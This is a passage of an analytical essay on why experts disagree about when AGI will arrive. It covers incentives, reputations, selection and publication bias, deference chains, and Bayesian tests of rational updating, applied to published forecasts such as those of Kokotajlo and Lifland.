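People can also make mistakes that suit their employers without being influenced by money. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20% faster. If an employee of an AI company had made the same mistake, we might have attributed it to their shares in the company.

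Critics have incentives too. A professor who has spent years developing a different kind of AI could lose funding and standing if scaling succeeds. Someone who raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe may raise more if the catastrophe seems close. These motives are plausible, but their effect on anyone's forecast is hard to measure.

A motive for making a claim is a good reason to give someone's testimony less weight. Suppose a company head has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is close if it is, and a 60% chance if it isn't, and otherwise says that it is far away. The announcement that AGI is close would favour an early date by only 1.5 to one, whereas a statement that it is far away would favour a late date by four to one. These figures are illustrative, but they show why we should pay particular attention to people who make claims against their own interests.

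### Reputations

An expert known for predicting a particular arrival date may be embarrassed to change it. Cowen and Hanson observe that people rarely feel ashamed of disagreeing, while those who agree too easily seem to lack "the courage of their convictions". Several academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or destroy their identity.

Some experts do reverse themselves in public, which would be rare if reputation were a strong influence. Erdil and Cotra have both moved their dates much earlier, Karpathy changed his tone about AI agents within two months, and Christiano said in advance how much losing a bet would change his view. These people have a reputation for careful forecasting, so changing their minds may damage their standing less than it would for someone known mainly for one opinion.

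A published position can also stay the same after the opinion behind it has changed. *AI 2027* kept its date after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. One of its writers explained, in a discussion of the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *broad timelines*, that the draft was nearly finished and changing the date would have meant a lot of rewriting. A reader worried that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the whole group as people who are always wrong.

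### Who becomes an expert?

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose 1,000 students have seen the same evidence, and half of them expect AGI within 20 years. If 10% of that half and only 2% of the other half go to work on AGI, the field gains 50 people who expect AGI soon and ten who don't. A survey of these 60 newcomers would find that 83% expect it soon, although they know nothing that the other students don't.

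Past predictions give some idea of how large this effect could be. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Dates 50 years apart were common. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check came within five years of the person's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about 20 years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important but is unlikely to embarrass them during their career.

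Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether an expert made a prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then compared four groups properly.

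| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In tiny samples, AGI researchers predict that advanced AI will arrive sooner than other AI researchers do, which is the difference selection would produce. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the gap between the two groups' median predictions at about two decades. It treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, because AGI researchers may also know more about the subject.

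We could separate selection from expertise by surveying people before they enter the field and again several years later. If selection explains the gap, people about to enter the field should already expect AGI sooner than their classmates. If expertise explains it, their forecasts should change as they learn. Existing surveys can't separate the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports checks on whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond, but those checks don't measure why people became AI researchers.

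Selection also affects which predictions the public hears. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will discuss it, and the others may not mention it. Experts as a whole can then seem more confident of early dates than they are, even if no expert is biased. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates very roughly that the dates in public statements are earlier than those in surveys by less than a decade.

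### Copying within a community

Armstrong and Sotala's mistake is a good example of how opinions spread. Sarma and colleagues quoted their claim about experts and non-experts in 2026, ten years after Grace had corrected it. Someone who read both the original and the later work might think the claim had two sources, but it had only one, which was wrong.

Forecasts can spread in the same way. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums answered a survey about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. They named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common answers were Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy. The respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical even of those forums. Some may also have exaggerated their independence, since these communities admire people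 who work things out for themselves.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), the post that advertised the survey, suggested that everything people in the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people. A commenter recalled that in 2018, more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach some milestone. When he asked why, they said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those people, and they had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen people were all repeating his opinion.

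Imitation reduces disagreement within groups without bringing the groups closer together. If everyone in two groups moves halfway towards their own group's average probability of AGI by 2035, the differences within each group halve, but the gap between the two averages stays the same.

| | Ana's group | Ben's group |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 30%, 50%, 70% | 5%, 10%, 30% |
| After | 40%, 50%, 60% | 10%, 12.5%, 22.5% |

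The averages stay at 50% and 15%, but the groups no longer overlap. At the start, the most sceptical person in Ana's group agreed with the least sceptical person in Ben's. Now nobody in one group agrees with anybody in the other, although no new evidence has appeared and everyone has been willing to compromise. The gap can grow if people also react against outsiders. Another commenter on the post worried that when Gary Marcus says current methods can't produce AGI, some people in the AI safety community become more confident that it is coming soon.

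This is why counting opinions overstates the evidence. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 91 forecasters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number of independent forecasters is 9.1. Adding another 900 would still leave it below ten. Sarma and colleagues warn that laboratories and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. Agreement between experts and laypeople can mislead us in the same way because, as AI Impacts points out, the laypeople may have got their opinions from the experts.

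The usual remedy is for people to publish both their own impression and an estimate adjusted for other people's views, and to say whom they deferred to. One commenter on *broad timelines* reports probabilities close to his own impression to avoid starting a chain of deference. Adjusting for other people's views would give him a somewhat later median and a wider range.

He admitted that he couldn't fully separate the two, because his impression came from talking to many people. Even someone who accepts only technical arguments may be deferring to others without noticing. If Ana hears five arguments for early AGI from a friend who never mentions the counterarguments, her impression depends partly on which arguments the friend chose. Reporting two figures reduces double counting but can't eliminate it.

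### Does bias explain the spread?

It is fairly easy to show that a bias exists, but to show that it explains why experts disagree, we would need to know how far it moves their forecasts and how much disagreement would remain without it. AI Impacts roughly estimates that selection might account for up to two decades of difference between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and publication bias for less than one decade. These effects are large, but individual dates in the 2023 survey differed by far more, so most of the spread must have other causes.

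A bias that affects everyone in a group equally shifts the group's average but leaves its members as far apart as before, so it can't explain disagreement inside the group. Imitation should bring members closer together, so the wide disagreement among people who work side by side suggests that many of them are thinking for themselves.

Accusations of bias don't settle who is right. Ben can say that Ana's salary depends on AGI coming soon, and Ana can say that Ben has built his career on doubting it. Both accusations may be true, but neither changes when AGI will arrive. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as emotional arousal or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, but they admit that people can emphasise whichever signs make their opponents look worse.

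### Can stubbornness help a field?

A group may benefit from disagreement even if some of its members are unreasonable. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do badly if everyone works on the most promising method. Suppose 100 AI researchers have a 60% chance of reaching AGI if they all work on scaling. If 20 of them look for a new paradigm instead, the scaling team's chance falls only to 58%, because the last 20 researchers added little, and the smaller team has a 20% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 66%.

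Even if all 100 agree that scaling is the better bet, the 20 can have a selfish reason to switch, because a 20% chance shared among 20 people gives each more expected credit than a 58% chance shared among 80. Kitcher thought such motives could divide researchers between approaches better than a pure desire to work on the most likely theory would. Michael Strevens later argued that the custom of giving the credit to whoever makes a discovery first has a similar benefit.

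In 2010, Kevin Zollman made a case for stubborn beliefs as well as selfish motives. In his model, researchers keep choosing whichever of two methods seems better to them and learn from the results. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone may drop it, and nobody will then collect the evidence that would have changed their minds. His historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after a 1954 study failed to find the bacteria. Researchers in the model are less likely to make this mistake if they start with strong opinions or if each hears from only a few colleagues, but if both conditions hold, they may never agree.

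Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that hearing from fewer colleagues helps only when there are few researchers, each experiment yields little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. Otherwise, researchers who share everything are about as likely to find the better method, and they find it sooner. This criticism mostly doesn't affect Zollman's point about strong opinions, but it weakens the idea that AI's rival communities benefit from ignoring each other.

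Zollman's argument applies better to algorithms than to forecasts. If everybody gave up on new paradigms, nobody would learn whether one could work. But if Ben changed his mind about when AGI will arrive, METR would still test the same models and everyone would still see the results. So his stubbornness about dates doesn't help anyone gather evidence, and it misleads anyone who relies on his forecast.

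Even in work on algorithms, people can pursue a programme without believing that it will probably succeed. Cowen and Hanson mention that scientists may work harder if they are unreasonably optimistic about their projects, but a researcher can also choose a long shot because few others are working on it. People who plan for AGI make similar choices. The commenter on *broad timelines* gave full automation of AI research only a 50% chance of arriving within five years, but thought most people should prepare for early dates because their work would achieve more if AGI came soon. Ord defended slow projects such as writing books. He estimated that a book had a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, so it kept 80% of its expected value.

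## How much disagreement should one have expected beforehand?

Before we blame incentives, imitation or stubbornness for the disagreement among AI forecasts, we need to know how far apart careful people would have been without them. Forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet is hard, so honest forecasters will disagree, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how much. Probability theory also bears on whether anyone could have predicted who would give the later date, and on how much each person should have changed their mind since.

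### How far apart should the dates be?

In their 2023 conversation, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of four, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Each number is about three times the one before, so it makes sense to measure the gaps as ratios by taking natural logarithms. The logarithms are 1.39, 2.56 and 3.69, and their standard deviation is about 1.15. For someone one standard deviation from the middle of such a group, the waiting time is the middle one multiplied or divided by about 3.2.

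Suppose that all the experts start with the same prior for the logarithm of the waiting time, a bell curve with standard deviation t. Each then forms an impression of the evidence. The impressions are right on average, but each has its own independent error, with standard deviation s. By Bayes' rule, an expert should give the impression a weight of t² ÷ (t² + s²) and leave the rest of the weight on the prior. The experts' estimates will then have a standard deviation of

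spread = t² × s ÷ (t² + s²)

The table shows the results for t = 2.3, with the standard deviations converted back into ratios, so a 10 means "ten times too long or too short".

| Typical error in an impression | Spread of the experts' estimates | Each expert's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| 150 | 2.4 | 8.1 |

The experts nearly agree if their impressions are very good, because they all come close to the truth. They also stay fairly close together if their impressions are very poor, because they sensibly ignore them and stick to the prior. The spread is greatest when s equals t, and even then it is only half of t. So a spread of 1.15 needs a shared prior with a standard deviation of at least 2.3, which is a factor of ten either way. If that prior was centred on 13 years, the experts must have started out thinking there was nearly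 a one-in-three chance that the wait would be under 16 months or over 130 years. That prior is very vague, but it isn't absurd for someone who hasn't yet looked at the evidence.

The model also implies that the experts' estimates should be less spread out than each expert's own forecast. In *broad timelines*, Ord shows that the three experts' 2023 forecasts overlapped a lot, and he thinks you could do a lot worse than to mix them together. If they had given narrow ranges around such different dates, at least one of them would have been overconfident. We can estimate two of the widths from the chances that Cotra (20%) and Erdil (6%) gave AGI by 2027. If we treat AGI and the automation of remote jobs as the same target, each figure implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, comfortably more than the 1.15 spread between the experts' estimates. With a width of 1.5, the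 model gives a shared prior with a standard deviation of about 2.3 and impressions that are typically wrong by a factor of seven.

So the three could have disagreed this much without any of them being biased or unreasonable. But they took part because they disagreed, so they weren't a fair sample of experts. If an organiser picks the earliest, the middle and the latest of 20 forecasters, the three will on average be almost twice as spread out as the 20. In that case the shared prior would need to span a factor of only about three and a half either way to explain their disagreement. The experts' errors also aren't independent. People who read the same papers will make some of the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't push their estimates apart.

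The more serious limitation is that the model describes experts who haven't heard each other's estimates. Once Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had exchanged medians, each could have worked out the others' impressions and combined all three. They should then have given the same date, somewhere near Cotra's if the prior was centred there, and each should have become more confident. The model can therefore explain why their dates differed so much at first, but not why they still did after the exchange.

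### Who will give the later date?

Even if we expect disagreement, we might not expect to know its direction. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) proved that two rational people with a common prior can't tell each other which way they will disagree.

Suppose Ana puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 50%. She expects that next month, after Ben has heard from her and perhaps learned something new, his estimate will be lower than hers is now. Hanson's theorem implies that she can't tell him so. Ben would take her remark as a sign that he was still giving her evidence too little weight, and she should take his expected resistance as a sign that he knows something she has underrated. Both can work this out beforehand and adjust their estimates, which leaves Ana with no predicted direction of disagreement to announce.

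The proof uses the same block of states as Aumann's. Call Ana's estimate X and her expectation of Ben's later estimate Z. Both come from the same prior, so their averages within the block must be equal, and the differences Z − X must average zero. If it is common knowledge that Z is never above X, none of the differences can be positive, so all of them must be zero.

This result is more practical than Aumann's because it applies in the middle of a conversation, whereas Aumann's theorem describes the end of one, and because it still holds if people keep acquiring private information. It also suggests a survey. We could ask AI experts whether a named opponent's forecast next year will be higher or lower than their own forecast today, and show the opponent their answers. Hanson thought this kind of test would be easier than earlier ones, though still far from easy.

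In the shared-prior model, somebody has to have the latest date, but once the experts have talked, nobody should be able to predict who it will be next time. AI experts would almost certainly fail this test. Anyone who read the 2023 conversation could have predicted that Erdil would still be giving later dates than Kokotajlo in 2026, and neither man would have objected to the prediction. This predictability is stronger evidence than the size of the gap against the assumption that the experts are rational and share a prior. We can't tell from the theorem whether the cause is different priors or a failure to take each other seriously.

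### Predictable changes of mind

A similar rule applies to a single person over time. If Ana is rational, her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If the two differ, she should revise her probability now.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked for Open Philanthropy, discusses how people break this rule in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He first explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper, you can be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise. But it will rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is zero.

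The rule does limit how far anyone can expect their estimate to move. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance can't think it more than 10% likely that she will one day give it 10%, because that alone would bring her expected future estimate above 1%. Carlsmith suspects that many people who dismiss the dangers of AI expect to meet a really impressive system and would be much more worried if they did. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of disaster at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so their estimate should already be 42%. But the model seems abstract from a distance, so they guess that seeing it would raise their estimate to only 20%, and they report 18%.

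He thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by then. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if the systems exist, and he realised he would be more frightened than an 8% risk implies if he were looking at such a system.

The rule covers only the changes of mind that you expect to be reasonable, so it doesn't require everyone to adopt their future fears in advance. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today. He tends to trust his future views about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call.

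The rule applies to probabilities, not medians, which matters for arrival dates. Suppose Ana's median is 13 years away and her forecast is as wide as Cotra's seemed to be. If five years pass without AGI or any other news, she has to rule out arrival in those years, and her median moves from 13 years after her original forecast to about 21. She could have predicted that she would make this move if AGI didn't arrive. The shift to later dates is balanced by the chance, about one in four, that AGI would arrive within the five years.

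So a forecaster who learns nothing should keep giving later dates. 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had moved its dates earlier in recent years. Metaculus users moved the most, cutting their estimate from about 50 years away to about five within four years. Since AGI hadn't arrived in the meantime, which should have pushed their dates later, they must have had more good news about AI progress, or reacted to it more strongly, than the change in dates suggests. It isn't suspicious in itself that all the groups moved together, because the same language models surprised all of them.

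### A test that needs only the forecasts

We rarely know what a forecaster expected to learn, so it is hard to tell whether a change of mind was predictable. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that avoids this problem because it needs only a record of someone's probabilities over time.

The idea is that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something, and should therefore become more certain. The test measures uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability. This is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. It measures movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a rational person, whatever kind of evidence she is receiving,

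expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts at 25%. Half the time the first toss is tails and she drops to zero, a movement of 0.0625. The other half of the time she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

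Now suppose that Ana's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 40%, 25%, 50% and 30% in successive years. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.04, which add up to 0.165. Her uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.21, which is a reduction of −0.05, so her movement exceeds her reduction in uncertainty by 0.215.

One such record proves nothing, even though it looks bad. An event given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the forecaster may well pass through 50%, where uncertainty is highest, before learning that it has. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test only on collections of forecasts with a total movement of at least three, which would take about 18 records like Ana's. If the excess persisted over that many separate questions, luck would be a poor explanation.

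When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement in the forecasts than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to have the same problem on others. Prices in a large sports betting market had almost exactly the right amount of movement, excluding the rapid fluctuations that come from trading itself.

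Forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before it arrived, and too little when people underreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Much of the news about AI is weak signals, such as a slightly better benchmark score or a disappointing product launch. If forecasters behave like the people in that research, their forecasts will change too much from month to month and too little when something important happens.

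### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is the best record of AI forecasters changing their minds. It lists the median dates for AGI that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave over several years. The last row applies the change of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

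| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and have been within about five years of each other since the end of 2024. This is the clearest case of convergence in the debate, but not all of it came from evidence about AI. Lifland at first discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were selected for believing in them. In mid-2024 he moved his forecast to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending a lot of time around such people. The two also built their later forecasts on a shared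 model.

Lifland's dates moved earlier five times in a row before moving later. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have matched only one time in 16, and the passing of time alone should have pushed his dates later. So he may have been updating too slowly. But we are looking at him because he published an unusually good record, and one record proves little here, as in the movement test.

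That test doesn't apply directly to a list of dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected dates, however erratic, could be quite likely for some rational person, because we can't call a change large without knowing how uncertain she was. The squared changes in her expected date should on average equal the fall in her variance (the square of the standard deviation).

The squared changes in Kokotajlo's median forecast from January 2025 to April 2026, measured in years, add up to about six. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, so his standard deviation was at least nine years. A fall from 9.3 years to nine, too small for anyone to notice, would reduce the variance by about as much as the squared changes add up to. This is only a rough check because it treats his medians as means. His revisions were small compared with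 the uncertainty he had always admitted, though some newspapers made them sound like a retreat. Some also exaggerated the change by comparing the year he once thought most likely with his new median.

Metaculus users also moved their forecasts later. 80,000 Hours reports that in the year to February 2026, the dates by which users gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance each moved back by two years. If their earlier forecast had the usual shape, with a long tail of late dates, a year without AGI would have moved the median back by between one and two years even without any disappointment with AI. The same effect explains between one and two of the three and a half years by which Kokotajlo's forecast moved back during 2025. He attributed his first move that year, from 2027 to 2028, mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much would remain to be done after AI had mastered the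 benchmarks. By November, when his forecast was 2030, he said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

In April 2026 both men reversed direction. Programming agents had improved faster than they expected, and they now thought that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. They revised the doubling time in response to measurements, but Kokotajlo's lower estimate reflects a change in what he thought the measurements meant, and it is harder to know whether he could have foreseen that.

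Some of the movement in such records is probably noise. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster compared their own dates with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew the comparison after thinking more carefully and admitted that their views weren't "that stable on reflection". Such noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin argue that if someone's real opinion fluctuates at random, the test should count it against them.

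The questions have changed as well. The date of 2070 given for Kokotajlo in 2018 is reconstructed from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", and his recent ones are for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the project's documents had implied that they were allowing for government intervention and other delays. Anyone who had been allowing for delays would now give an earlier date without having changed their mind. The Metaculus question has kept its definition, but its median can move without any individual changing their forecast, because people join and leave the site.

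The August update also shows the opposite pattern from Ana's. The medians hardly moved, but the forecasters became somewhat more confident because three ways of estimating when AI would replace programmers had given similar answers. This is reasonable if it happens once, but a forecaster who always became more confident without ever changing their median would probably be seeing only what they expected to see.

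### When should the gap close?

In the shared-prior model, disagreement can grow before it shrinks as evidence comes in. When experts have almost no evidence, they all stay near the prior. As their impressions improve, they give those impressions more weight, and because the impressions differ, their estimates move apart. The spread starts to fall only when the typical error in an impression is smaller than the uncertainty in the prior. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) raise the harder puzzle of how additional public information can push two people persistently further apart. This can happen when each person has a private view of what the information measures, as AI experts do about benchmarks.

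An individual's uncertainty can grow too. When the AI Futures Project was asked whether a year of data should narrow its forecasts, it said that the data should on average, but that the forecasts could easily widen. If progress is slower than expected, the likely dates move into a period when computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly, so the same amount of remaining work could take many more years.

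Whether the experts have come closer together also depends on how we measure the gap. In years, Erdil and Kokotajlo have converged a lot since 2023. Measured as a ratio, as in the model, the gap narrowed and then widened again. Erdil's date was ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's in 2023, between four and five times as far when Ord compared them in 2026 (2045 and 2030), and more than ten times as far that November (2040 and 2027). We shouldn't read much into the exact ratios, because the two men are forecasting different events and a ratio changes quickly when one date is only a year away. But the overall pattern suggests that they disagree about the pace of AI development about as much as they ever did.

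Waiting will not be enough either. Suppose both forecasts are as wide as Erdil's seemed to be in 2023, and three years pass with neither full automation nor any other news. Kokotajlo's median would move from late 2027 to about 2032 and Erdil's from 2040 to about 2045, so they would still be 13 years apart.
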